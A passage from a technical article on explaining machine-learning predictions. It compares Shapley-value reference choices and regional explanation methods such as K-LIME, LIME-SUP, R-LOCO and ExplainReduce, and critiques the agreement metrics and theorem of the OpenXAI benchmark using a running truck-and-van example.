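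They describe the choice between the two versions as a catch-22, because the marginal version relies on impossible combinations of features and the conditional version can credit features that the model ignores. Merrick and Taly illustrate the second problem with a hiring model that accepts all men and no women. In their data, everyone who is good at lifting is a man. For a man who is good at lifting, the conditional version gives sex and lifting ability equal scores of 0.05, even though the model uses only sex. The marginal version gives sex 0.10 and lifting ability 0.

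The conditional version is also harder to compute, because it needs the distribution of the unknown features given each set of known ones. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, avoid this problem by using artificial data with known distributions, including mixtures of normal distributions like the running example. For real data the distribution has to be estimated, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models to do this.

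*Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) takes a simpler approach, cohort Shapley, which replaces v(S) with an average over the real cases that resemble the explained one on every feature in S. This never creates an impossible vehicle, but someone has to decide what counts as similar, and the average may include very few cases. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) notes that researchers usually recommend dividing a continuous feature into only a modest number of bins.

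Cohort Shapley does not solve the problem of differing effects. In the original running example, the cohort of vehicles with similar x1 and x2 is still 80% trucks, so the van's scores would again be about (1.6, 1.2, −0.8). *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) describes the method as a form of conditional Shapley value based on the observed data, which explains why it shares this weakness.

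### Which reference to use and what to disclose

To learn what drives the outcome within a group, the analyst should use reference cases from that group. If membership is uncertain, it is better to compute the scores separately for each plausible group and report them with the group probabilities. This works only if the model has learned the groups' rules, which the pooled linear model has not.

The whole population is the right reference for learning how a case differs from all the cases the model handles. Auditors should also use the whole population, but add a comparison with cases from other groups that match on every other feature, such as a truck with the same x1 and x2 as the van. This isolates the effect of group membership on the prediction.

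For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting marginal values by default and discussing conditional ones when the correlation between features is structural and meaningful. This seems sensible for audits. But when groups differ in their features, it is usually better to restrict the reference population to one group than to switch to conditional values for the whole population. In the example above, those conditional values still gave x1 a score of 1.1.

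Sarpong and Commey consider a Shapley value underdetermined if the report does not say how v(S) was defined. Readers cannot safely guess. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional version standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used software for tree models, default to the marginal one. The choice of reference cases can also be abused. *RelShap* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a manipulated or heavily skewed reference population can substantially distort the scores. A report should therefore state:

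- which cases make up the reference population, how many there are, and how the analyst selected or summarised them
- the base value, since it contains everything that the reference cases have in common with the explained case
- whether the values are marginal or conditional, how the analyst estimated any conditional distribution, and which software version produced them
- how much the scores and their ranking change when the analyst draws new reference cases

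For the van, such a report could begin: "Compared with 500 randomly chosen van trips, whose average prediction is 0, door openings add 2 units to this prediction and cold adds nothing. These are marginal Shapley values, and they do not measure how vans differ from trucks."

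## Explaining predictions by region or cluster

Comparing the van at (2, 1, 3) only with other vans gives it the right Shapley values, but the analyst first has to know which trips belong together. Regional explanation methods search for these groups by dividing the data into parts. They give every case in a part the same explanation, usually the coefficients of one linear surrogate. This is less detailed than explaining each case separately, but the analyst doesn't have to choose a neighbourhood width for every case, and the full set of explanations is short enough to read.

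Some methods group cases with similar inputs, others search for regions where a simple surrogate reproduces the model's responses, and others explain every case and then cluster the explanations.

### Clustering the inputs

K-LIME, which Hall, Gill and colleagues (2017) describe in *Machine Learning Interpretability with H2O Driverless AI*, runs k-means on the feature values and fits a linear surrogate to the model's predictions in each cluster. It chooses the number of clusters, K, that gives the highest R² between the surrogates' predictions and the model's. To explain one case, it multiplies each coefficient by the case's feature value and reports the products as "reason codes", which are contributions against a baseline of zero. In one example, a model predicted a 74% probability of default for a credit card customer. The surrogate for the customer's cluster predicted 82%, of which 25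 percentage points came from a payment that was two months late.

Suppose again that the model predicts 2·x1 when x3 is negative and 2·x2 otherwise. With two clusters, K-LIME would separate the trucks from the vans almost perfectly, and the van's reason codes would be (0, 2, 0).

However, k-means ignores the model. In the earlier example with two nearly identical measures of trip length, two clusters separated short trips from long ones, and both surrogates would have coefficients of (1.6, 0.4, 0). Searching over K helps here because, with three clusters, k-means does best by separating the vans and dividing the trucks' trips into short and long. This removes about 1.87 units of variance, while dividing all trips into three groups by length removes only 1.62. With most vans in a single cluster of their own, the R² rises well above the 0.68 for two clusters.

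The software also has a safeguard against irrelevant features. According to its documentation, *Interpreting a Model*, k-means uses at most the top quarter of the features, ranked by a random forest fitted to the model's predictions. If there are six features or fewer, it uses all of them, so the safeguard would not apply to this example.

### Splitting where the surrogate fits badly

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)*, use the model's responses to find the regions. Their method builds a decision tree with a linear surrogate in each leaf:

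1. Fit one linear regression to the model's predictions for all training cases.
2. For each feature and threshold, fit a separate regression on each side and add up the squared errors. Keep the split with the smallest total.
3. Repeat inside each new region until the surrogate fits well, the region becomes too small or the tree reaches a maximum depth.
4. Remove splits that barely improve the fit on validation data, then refit each surrogate with Lasso to drop unimportant features.

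In the running example, the single regression has an R² of 0.68. Splitting on x1 at zero would raise it to about 0.77, and splitting on x3 at zero raises it to 1, so the tree splits on x3 and stops. The two irrelevant measures of trip length would not change the tree, because splitting on them does not improve the fit.

A second version, LIME-SUP-D, splits where the model's derivatives change. Tree ensembles have no useful derivatives, so Hu and colleagues first approximate the ensemble with a neural network.

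They compared both versions with K-LIME on 50,000 simulated cases with a yes-or-no outcome, whose log-odds were

−1 + 0.5·x1 + 1.5·max(x2 − 1, 0) − 0.5·x3² + 0.5·x4·(x5 + x6)

The six features were independent and normally distributed. Hu and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model and gave each method eight regions or clusters. They tried three versions of K-LIME, each with a different distance measure. They also compared the methods on two lending datasets. The table shows the R² between the surrogates and the boosted-tree model on test data.

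| | LIME-SUP | LIME-SUP-D | K-LIME, three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.831 | 0.830 | 0.621 to 0.679 |
| Personal loans | 0.754 | 0.727 | 0.559 to 0.588 |
| Mortgages | 0.975 | 0.967 | 0.959 to 0.962 |

In the simulation, K-LIME also fitted considerably better than a single linear surrogate, which had an R² of only about 0.27. LIME-SUP fitted better than K-LIME, even within K-LIME's clusters.

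The simulation is a hard case for K-LIME because the features form one round cloud, where Hu and colleagues acknowledge that clustering is not meaningful. They also fixed K at eight, although K-LIME normally selects K automatically. If each group forms its own cluster, as trucks and vans do, the two approaches should perform about equally well. The results therefore favour LIME-SUP mainly when the analyst has no reason to expect groups with different effects to have different inputs as well.

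LIME-SUP's regions do not always correspond to groups, either. The tree in the simulation split first on x3, then on x4, then on x2. The effect of x3 is a curve, which the tree approximated with a rising line on one side of zero and a falling line on the other. The splits on x2 also followed a bend in the effect of x2. Only the splits on x4 separated cases in which other features, x5 and x6, had different effects. An analyst can tell these two kinds of split apart by checking which coefficients change across the split. If only the splitting feature's coefficient changes, its effect is probably curved, but if other coefficients change, it may be a switching feature.

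LIME-SUP is also known as SLIM (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023, *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*). In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) tested 12 ways to summarise a random forest on 11 simulated settings and 67 datasets. For regression, SLIM was the best general choice for reproducing the forest's predictions. They warn, however, that a surrogate can match a forest's predictions while relying on different variables. Two other methods did well at using the same variables as the forest. When features are correlated, a high R² is therefore weak evidence that a region's coefficients belong to the right features.

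### Clustering explanations

*Explainable AI as a Social Microscope* (Sargsyan, Karapetyan and colleagues, 2018) trained a random forest on 861 pupils to predict whether their grades were high or low, explained each prediction with LIME and ran k-means on the LIME coefficients. In two of the four clusters, test scores mattered more to the predictions than average, and these two differed mainly in how much the pupils' ability to pay attention mattered. Household spending on food varied much more within these clusters than within clusters based on the pupils' features, so the method had grouped pupils from quite different backgrounds. There was no known correct grouping to check the clusters against, and any instability in the LIME coefficients would carry over to the clusters.

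Whether such clustering finds groups depends on the kind of score. In the running example, the gradient of an accurate model is (2, 0, 0) for almost every truck and (0, 2, 0) for almost every van, so any clustering algorithm would separate them. Shapley values are much less suitable because they are contributions, which vary with x1 and x2 within each group. They are 0.8·x1, 1.2·x2 and 0.8·(x2 − x1) for a van, and 1.8·x1, 0.2·x2 and 0.2·(x1 − x2) for a truck, and all of these average zero in both groups. With two clusters, k-means would mainly separate vehicles with high x1 from vehicles with low x1, and each cluster would still contain 80% trucks. Dividing each contribution by the feature's distance from its average would fix this for x1 and x2, except where that distance is close to zero.

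### R-LOCO

Amoukou and Brunel cluster a different quantity, the increase in error when the model has to do without a feature. Averaged over all cases, this is a global importance measure called LOCO, for "leave out covariates". Their regional version, R-LOCO, works as follows:

1. **Train the models.** Train one model on all the features, then one more for each feature, leaving that feature out.
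2. **Compute the loss changes.** For each case and feature, subtract the full model's squared error from the error of the model without the feature. Divide by the variance of the outcome.
3. **Cluster the cases.** Each case now has a list of loss changes, one per feature. Cluster the cases on these lists instead of on their feature values.
4. **Average within clusters.** The average loss changes in a cluster are the explanation for all its members.
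5. **Assign new cases.** The outcome of a new case is unknown, so assign the case to a cluster by its distance from the members' feature values.

For a truck in the running example, leaving out x1 reduces the best prediction to zero, which adds an error of 4·x1². Leaving out x2 changes nothing. Without x3, the best prediction is 1.6·x1 + 0.4·x2, which adds 0.16·(x1 − x2)². The corresponding figures for a van are 0, 4·x2² and 2.56·(x1 − x2)². If the clusters match the groups, averaging and dividing by the outcome's variance of 4 gives these scores:

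| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Vans | 0 | 1 | 1.28 |

Vans correctly get a score of zero for x1. Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies entirely within one region, the coefficients of other regions do not affect its scores for features that do not define the borders. The switching feature x3 ranks first for vans because a model without it treats them mostly as trucks. The x3 score of 1.28 is the same error that gave the pooled model an R² of −0.28 for vans.

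R-LOCO scores have no sign and are not effects per unit, so they cannot be compared directly with an effect vector. Amoukou and Brunel mention that one could instead fit a linear model within each cluster, which would give the coefficients.

Step 5 needs a correction if clusters differ in size. As published, the rule adds up a case's distances to all members of each cluster and picks the cluster with the smallest sum, which favours small clusters. With 80 trucks and 20 vans, a truck at the centre of its group is about 1.6 from the average truck and 6.2 from the average van. The sums are about 128 and 123, so the rule would assign this truck to the vans. Using the average distance instead of the sum avoids this.

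### How R-LOCO scored against LIME and Shapley values

Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on three artificial models whose features were independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1. The simplest was

f = X1 + X2 if X6 ≤ 0, and X3 + X4 otherwise

Feature X5 had no effect. The score for each case was the number of a method's two highest-ranked features that belonged to the active pair, leaving out X6 because it defines the regions. If two of the remaining five features were chosen at random, 40% of the choices would be correct on average. The second model added curved effects, and the third added products of features. The table gives the average share of correct features over 50 runs, along with chance rates calculated the same way.

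| | Linear | Curved | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO with the true regions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO, clustering the inputs | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Global LOCO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shapley values | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Random choice | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Global LOCO scores 0.50 on the linear model because it gives the same four features equal importance for every case. Shapley values score surprisingly low, at or below chance in all three tests. In the linear model, the exact Shapley value of an active feature is 0.75 times the feature's value, and that of an inactive one is 0.25 times its value, so ranking the features by absolute score should find about 80% of the active ones. Ranking by signed score would find about 47%, which might explain much of the gap, although Amoukou and Brunel describe using absolute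 values.

Counting non-zero coefficients also puts contributions at a disadvantage. If X1 is 0.1 and X3 is 0.9 in a case where X1 is active, their Shapley values are 0.075 and 0.225, and the ranking counts as an error. The ranking is partly due to the influence of the other region, which is a real weakness. But X1 also gets a low score because its value is close to average, and a contribution should be low in that case. R-LOCO avoids this because it averages over a whole cluster, where X1 is usually further from zero.

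LIME ran with its default settings. A surrogate on the raw features, with artificial cases centred on the explained case, would have ranked the active pair first for every case, apart from sampling noise. This is because more than half of the sample always lies on the case's own side of the border. The model's gradient would have scored 1.00. The experiment is good evidence against default LIME, but it does not show that regions are needed to find the active features. R-LOCO has the advantage of needing only the data and the outcomes, whereas LIME requires running the model on new inputs.

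Amoukou and Brunel also compared methods on two real datasets. They set each method's top-ranked features to zero and measured how much worse a boosted-tree model predicted. R-LOCO was best throughout on the diabetes data. On the California housing data, it was best for the top three features, but an earlier regional method was slightly better beyond that. Clustering SHAP values did not improve on ordinary SHAP in the diabetes data, which fits the problem with clustering contributions.

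### Does clustering on loss changes find the regions?

Amoukou and Brunel argue theoretically that clustering on loss changes is better than clustering on inputs. They suppose that k-means has placed two cluster centres at the average inputs of the two regions, which gives a rule that assigns cases by X6 alone. They describe this as merely rediscovering the switching variable, but the rule is exactly right, since X6 alone determines which pair is active.

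All six features have the same spread, so splitting any of them at zero removes the same amount of variance, and k-means would split on X6, the switching feature, only one time in six. The clusters that Amoukou and Brunel obtained from the inputs are consistent with this, because a decision tree fitted to them split first on X5, the irrelevant feature. Clustering the inputs still scored 0.89, probably because many of the clusters were small enough to lie mostly on one side of the border.

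Clustering on loss changes also might not recover the regions. The average loss changes differ between regions, but k-means might split the cases another way. With exact loss changes for the linear model, dividing the cases by region removes 0.11 units of variance, while separating the cases with the largest loss change for X6 from the rest removes about 0.13. In the experiment, k-means with two clusters nevertheless scored 0.98, so its clusters must have followed the regions closely.

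The running example is less favourable. Splitting the vehicles into trucks and vans removes 0.55 units of variance. Putting the trucks with x1 above 1.5 or below −1.5 in one cluster and all other vehicles in the other removes about 1.16, so k-means with two clusters would put our van in a cluster with 78% trucks. That cluster's scores would be about 0.43 for x1, 0.22 for x2 and 0.33 for x3, so x1 would rank first again. More clusters would help, because the van's loss changes of 0, 1 and 0.64 are unlike those of any truck.

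Amoukou and Brunel themselves give a case in which R-LOCO fails completely:

f = X2·sgn(X1)

Here sgn(X1) is 1 when X1 is positive and −1 when it is negative, so the effect of X2 reverses when X1 changes sign. Leaving out either feature reduces the best prediction to zero. Both loss changes are then X2² for either sign of X1, so no clustering algorithm can use them to separate the two regions. They suggest adding the signed differences between the predictions with and without each feature, but both differences equal f, so this does not help when X2 is symmetric around zero. For example, the cases X1 = X2 = 1 and X1 = X2 = −1 both have an output of 1 and the same list of loss changes and signed differences, (1, 1, 1, 1), although the slope of X2 is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Clustering on slopes would separate them.

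### Keeping a few of many local models

*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) starts with many local surrogates and selects a few to replace the rest. A surrogate "covers" a case if its output there is within a tolerance ε of the model's. The algorithm first picks the surrogate that covers the most cases, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most cases not yet covered. This greedy search always achieves at least 63% of the best coverage possible with the same number of surrogates. Other versions minimise the average error or balance error against coverage.

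Suppose each vehicle in the running example has an accurate surrogate and the error tolerance is 0.1. A truck's surrogate, (2, 0, 0), covers all the trucks and the 3% of vans whose x1 and x2 are nearly equal, which together make up 80.6% of all cases. The algorithm picks it first. A van's surrogate, (0, 2, 0), covers the remaining cases, so two surrogates are enough. ExplainReduce then assigns each case to the surrogate with the smallest error. For our van, the truck surrogate predicts 4 and the van surrogate predicts 2. The model also predicts 2, so the van is correctly assigned to the van surrogate.

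Unlike k-means on loss changes, this procedure does not depend on how far each feature is from its average. It also handles X2·sgn(X1), for which it would keep one surrogate with slope 1 and one with slope −1.

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested ExplainReduce on artificial data with four groups, each with its own random linear model and some noise. They computed the local models with SmoothGrad, which averages a model's gradient over small random changes to the input. ExplainReduce assigned most test cases to the correct group, and plots of the four models it selected closely resembled the true coefficients, though the researchers did not report a numerical measure of the match. The groups were also separate clusters in the inputs, which made the task easier because ExplainReduce assigns each new case to the same selected model as its nearest neighbour. Groups that overlap in their recorded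 features would be a harder test.

On 12 datasets, about five surrogates often had as low an error as the full set of 500. On some datasets, such as one on adult incomes, a single linear surrogate had a lower average error on test data than all the local ones, although it covered only about 60% of cases. Practitioners should include this baseline in any comparison.

The selected models come without a description of where each applies. Seppäläinen and colleagues note that their method ignores how the cases assigned to a model are distributed. To get such a description, the analyst can fit a small decision tree to the assignments. In the running example, the tree would split the cases by whether x3 is above or below zero.

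### Regions in which methods agree

GRANITE, by Herbinger and colleagues, looks for regions in which different explanation methods give the same answer. They attribute disagreement to two causes: methods treat interactions differently, and they treat correlated features differently. Three ways to score the van show the effect of an interaction, with the whole fleet as the reference population:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
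|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of learning the feature first | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.6 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Effect of learning the feature last | 0 | 2 | −1.6 |

All three answers are correct for the same model, and they disagree because x3 changes the effects of x1 and x2. In the region where x3 is positive, all three methods give (0, 2, 0).

The user of GRANITE picks two kinds of explanation, and the method builds a decision tree, choosing the splits that most reduce the total difference between the two explanations. GADGET, described earlier, is a special case. When GRANITE compares marginal with conditional explanations, it looks for regions where the features are nearly independent.

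Herbinger and colleagues applied it to the bike-rental data with three types of model. They found the regions on training data and measured the remaining disagreement on test data:

| Levels of splits | ICE curves against their average | Marginal against conditional curves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 26–30% | 36–37% |
| 2 | 10–12% | 15–18% |
| 3 | 3–4% | 11–16% |

Up to eight regions removed nearly all the disagreement due to interactions, but this could happen even if the data contained no groups. If the slope of one feature changed steadily with a second, evenly spread feature, dividing the second feature's range into two, four or eight equal parts would leave 25%, 6% or 1.6% of the disagreement. Herbinger and colleagues say that GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly, since smooth changes may require many regions.

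Agreement between methods also doesn't show that the model is right. The pooled linear model has no interactions, and the features in the running example are independent, so all three methods give the van the scores (3.2, 0.4, 0). GRANITE would find no disagreement and make no splits, even though all three rank the wrong feature first.

Regions can also show when a model gives a certain kind of output. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, look for input regions that make a model's output fall in a given range, and outside which it does not. Such a region might describe when predicted heater use is high, but a feature's effect could still vary between inputs in that region.

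### The number of regions

If there are too few regions, some of them mix groups, and if there are too many, the reader gets a long list of nearly identical explanations. The best way to choose the number of regions is to plot the surrogates' R² on held-out cases against it. In the running example, this R² rises from 0.68 to almost 1 when a second region is added and then stays flat. Choosing the number by R² on the training cases tends to give too many regions, because adding surrogates nearly always improves the fit to those cases.

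Using somewhat too many regions seems to do less harm than using too few. In the linear test of R-LOCO, k-means scored between 0.96 and 0.98 with 2, 4, 8 or 20 clusters. In the test with products of features, which had four true regions, it scored 0.57 with two clusters, 0.62 with four, 0.59 with eight and 0.64 with 20, so the score did not rise steadily.

An analyst can start with more regions than necessary and merge those with similar coefficients. Trees often repeat the same split in different branches. In the simulation by Hu and colleagues, all four branches at the third level split on x2 because its effect bends at the same point in each, so the eight regions contained only two distinct patterns for that feature.

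Minimum cluster sizes can hide small groups. When a cluster has fewer than 20 cases, K-LIME uses a surrogate fitted to the whole dataset instead of one fitted to that cluster. If the company had recorded only 15 van trips, K-LIME would explain them with coefficients that mostly reflect truck trips, even if k-means had separated the vans perfectly. It would be more honest to report that such a group has too few cases for an explanation.

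### Cases near a border

A regional explanation changes abruptly at a border. Two almost identical vehicles, one with x3 just below the border and one with x3 just above it, get the explanations (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). A vehicle at x3 = 0.231, which is equally likely to be a truck or a van, should get both explanations, with a probability of 50% each.

R-LOCO sets aside cases that are equally close to two clusters, but exact ties almost never happen with continuous features. Flagging every case whose distances to two clusters are similar is more useful. For a tree, the analyst can check whether a small change in the splitting feature, such as one within its measurement error, would move the case into another region.

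We can also calculate how far an explanation extends. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) searches for the largest box around a case in which a surrogate stays within a chosen error of the model. The box is a list of intervals, one for each feature, and a statistical test checks that the surrogate is accurate in, for example, 99% of the box's volume. For our van and the surrogate 2·x2, the box would extend down to about x3 = 0 and place almost no limit on x1 or x2. The lower limit on x3 shows where the border is and that the van is far from it.

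Havasi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, even approximating the largest box takes a number of model runs that grows like the number of ways to choose half of the features, which is about 155 million for 30 features. Their algorithm therefore finds a large box, not necessarily the largest, by building it up from boxes for smaller sets of features.

### Clusters that mix groups

If a share c of the cases in the vans' cluster are actually trucks, and these trucks are typical of their group, the surrogate's coefficients become (2c, 2 − 2c, 0). Its R² against the model's predictions falls to 1 − 2c(1 − c):

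| Trucks in the vans' cluster | x1 | x2 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.04 | 1.96 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.68 |

The R² changes more than the coefficients do, so it gives an early warning. The surrogate is fitted to a model's outputs, which contain no measurement noise, so an R² of 0.82 means that either the cluster mixes groups or the effects within it are nonlinear. A plot of the surrogate's errors against x1 − x2 would show the misplaced trucks along a separate line.

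Clustering errors affect small groups much more than large ones. Suppose 80 of 100 trips are by truck and 20 are by van. Moving 5% of the trucks into the vans' cluster adds 4 trucks to the 20 vans, so a sixth of the cluster is wrong. Moving 5% of the vans into the trucks' cluster adds 1 van to the 80 trucks, which changes the trucks' coefficients by only about 0.02.

R-LOCO scores shift in the same way. Amoukou and Brunel show that the influence of the wrong region is proportional to the share of misplaced cases. They recommend checking how much the loss changes vary within each cluster. In their linear test, this variance averaged 0.002 when they clustered on loss changes and 0.012 when they clustered on inputs. Low variance is not sufficient, though, because in the example X2·sgn(X1), cases with similar X2² have almost identical loss changes even when the effect of X2 has opposite signs.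 The analyst should therefore also fit a linear surrogate within each cluster and check its R².

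## Measuring agreement with the generating model

With real data, an analyst can check whether an explanation fits the model, but not whether it identifies the features that drive the outcome, because the effect vectors are unknown. With simulated data, the analyst can check this too by choosing the effect vectors, generating cases from them, training a model and comparing its explanations with the chosen vectors. The result depends heavily on the similarity metric, on what counts as the truth and on whether the analyst looks at each group separately.

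### Agreement metrics

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, provide a framework for comparing explanation methods. It includes six metrics that Krishna and colleagues had proposed for measuring how similar two lists of feature scores are:

- *Feature agreement* takes the K features with the largest absolute scores in each list and gives the share that the two lists have in common.
- *Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.
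- *Sign agreement* counts a shared feature only if its score has the same sign in both lists.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same sign.
- *Rank correlation* is Spearman's coefficient for the two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
- *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of all feature pairs that both lists put in the same order.

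With K = 1, feature agreement measures only whether the top feature is right. R-LOCO was tested using feature agreement with K = 2, excluding the switching feature.

None of the six metrics takes the size of the scores into account beyond their order. *Cosine similarity* does so in part. For an explanation e and a truth t, it is

e·t / (|e| · |t|)

where |e| is the length of the vector e. It is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Doubling every score leaves it unchanged, so an analyst who cares about the actual size of an effect should add the *Euclidean distance*, |e − t|.

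The pooled model in the running example has coefficients (1.6, 0.4, 0), while the true effect vectors are (2, 0, 0) for group A and (0, 2, 0) for group B. The metrics give:

| | Group A | Group B | Average over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-feature agreement | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Rank correlation | 0.87 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.57 | 2.26 | 0.91 |

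The explanations name the right top feature for every truck but for none of the vans, which a benchmark that published only averages would show only as 80% agreement. The average rises as vans become rarer. If vans made up 1% of trips, the pooled coefficients would be (1.98, 0.02, 0) and the average top-feature agreement would be 0.99, although every van would still get the wrong top feature.

Feature agreement also depends on the choice of K. Each effect vector here has only one non-zero entry, so with K = 2 the score depends on how the software breaks the tie between the two zeros. With K = 3 the score is always 1, because both lists contain all three features.

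Different metrics can rank the same explanations differently. For a van, the explanation (1.1, 1, 0) has the wrong top feature and (1, 1.1, 1) has the right one. But the first is closer to the truth by both cosine similarity (0.67 versus 0.61) and Euclidean distance (1.49 versus 1.68).

Rahnama makes the same point, but with an example that doesn't support it. The truth is (0.32, 0.20, 0.42) and the two explanations are (0.21, 0.10, 0.32) and (0.21, 0.30, 0.12). The first explanation scores better on rank correlation (1 against −1), cosine similarity (0.99 against 0.82) and Euclidean distance (0.18 against 0.33, which the paper gives as 0.28). Rahnama concludes that the first is better only on rank correlation and that the second is better on the other two.

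Rahnama advises preferring rank-based metrics for tabular data because users usually see features sorted by importance. This is reasonable if the explanation is a ranked list, but the sizes of the scores also matter if someone will use them to estimate how much energy a change would save. Signs can matter more than rank or size. In the earlier example of Simpson's paradox, the pooled slope was 0.8 and the true slope was −1, so sign agreement is 0, although feature agreement is 1 because there is only one feature.

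### Data with ten groups

OpenXAI includes a synthetic data generator, SynthGauss, that resembles the running example but has more groups and features. Agarwal and colleagues use ten groups, which they call clusters, and 20 features. Within each group, the features are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. The centre of each group lies at 6 on its own axis and at 0 on all the others.

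Each group also gets a random *mask*, which makes each feature active with a probability of 25%, and a random weight between −1 and 1 for each feature. The weights of the active features form the group's effect vector. The dot product of this vector and a case's feature values gives the log-odds that the label is 1. The generator converts the log-odds to a probability and assigns the label 1 if the probability is above the median for the whole dataset. This rule gives each label to half the cases and adds no noise.

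Agarwal and colleagues describe the mask as the true explanation for every case in the group. Comparing explanations with this truth from the generator looks like an ideal test of whether they recover the effects within a group. The researchers say they use the six agreement metrics to make this comparison, but none of their published tables shows it.

### The scores for logistic regression

The tables report agreement with a ground truth only for logistic regression, and there the "truth" is the fitted model's own weights. This is the same vector for every case, whichever group the case belongs to. These are some of the results on the SynthGauss data:

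| | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.822 | 0.433 | 0.973 |
| Gradient times input | 0.555 | 0.210 | 0.895 |
| SHAP | 0.544 | 0.181 | 0.868 |
| Random scores | 0.155 | 0.052 | 0.008 |

The gradient's perfect scores follow from its definition. If a logistic regression has weights w and predicts a probability p, its gradient is p(1 − p)·w. This is always a positive multiple of w, so it has the same ranking and signs as w. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients average such gradients over several points, so they also score 1.000.

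SHAP scores low because the benchmark compares feature contributions with coefficients, so the low score is not evidence that SHAP describes the model badly. "Gradient times input", which multiplies each entry of the gradient by the feature's value, scores almost the same for the same reason, even though its outputs for this model are exactly proportional to each feature's contribution to the log-odds, measured from zero.

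LIME's result is more informative, since LIME reports slopes here. Agarwal and colleagues turned off the binning and sampled close to the explained case, so the surrogate's slopes should have been close to the model's weights. A rank correlation of 0.973 with a rank agreement of only 0.433 suggests that LIME mostly swapped features with similar weights. Rank agreement penalizes such swaps heavily, because exchanging two neighbours in the ranking puts both in the wrong position.

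The feature-agreement scores probably cover only the top few features. Agarwal and colleagues say they combine the results for all possible values of K. With 20 features, the random score would then be about 0.53, because agreement rises to 1 as K approaches 20. The reported random score is 0.155, which fits an average over K from 1 to 5. The random scores on the other datasets also fit an average that stops at about a quarter of the features.

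In the running example, the same benchmark would give the pooled linear model's gradient a perfect score for every van, because it would compare (1.6, 0.4, 0) with itself. How far the logistic regression's weights are from the groups' own effect vectors in the SynthGauss data is unknown, but as a rough estimate, a pooled model that averaged ten unrelated effect vectors of equal length would typically have a cosine similarity of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with each of them.

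The accuracy figures also suggest that one set of weights is not enough. The logistic regression classified 81.76% of test cases correctly, while a neural network with two hidden layers classified 90.32% correctly. The network is more interesting to explain because it can learn different effects for different groups, but Agarwal and colleagues don't report how well its explanations agree with a ground truth.

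The test adds a little noise to the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the network's predicted probability changes. The average change was 0.117 for LIME, 0.116 for gradients, 0.092 for SHAP and 0.053 for random scores. This checks the explanation against the network rather than against the groups' effects. It also favours methods that report slopes, because a small change in a feature alters the output in proportion to the slope, not to the feature's contribution to the output.

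### Whether an accurate model must use the right features

Agarwal and colleagues offer a theorem (Theorem 1) to connect the model with the generator. It assumes that the features are independent, the groups are well separated, and each group has a unique true explanation. It concludes that the most accurate model must follow the true explanation in every group. If this held, one could compare explanations of a very accurate model directly with the groups' effect vectors.

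The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the most accurate model ranks the features of some group incorrectly. Then one can construct another model that ranks them correctly, and this model "will be" more accurate, so the first was not the most accurate. The proof does not show that the second model is more accurate, and in general it need not be.

Take a group in which the label is 1 whenever x1 is positive, and x2 has no effect. A model could predict label 1 with a probability given by the log-odds

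x1·exp(3·x2)

The exponential factor is always positive, so the log-odds are positive exactly when x1 is, and every predicted label is correct. But the slope in x2 is 3·x1 times the slope in x1. If x1 follows a standard normal distribution, the irrelevant feature x2 has the steeper slope in about 74% of cases. The model is artificial, but it has the same accuracy as one that uses x1 alone. Accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary each case falls, while a local explanation also depends on how the predicted probability varies away from that boundary.

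A group's position can also reveal its labels. Suppose a SynthGauss group has five active features, each with a weight of 0.5, and one of them defines the group's centre. The log-odds then average 6 · 0.5 = 3, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the median probability is close to one half, about 99.6% of the group gets the label 1. A model can therefore use the group's position to predict 1 for every member, without learning any of the five effects. On 100 test cases from this group, it would make fewer than one extra error on average.

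This happens only if the feature that defines the centre is active, as it is for a quarter of the groups on average. Over many random draws of masks and weights, knowing only a case's group would give the right label roughly 60% of the time. A logistic regression can also use group membership, because each group's centre is shifted along its own axis and a weight on that feature works like a separate constant for the group. This may help explain how a single set of weights reached almost 82%.

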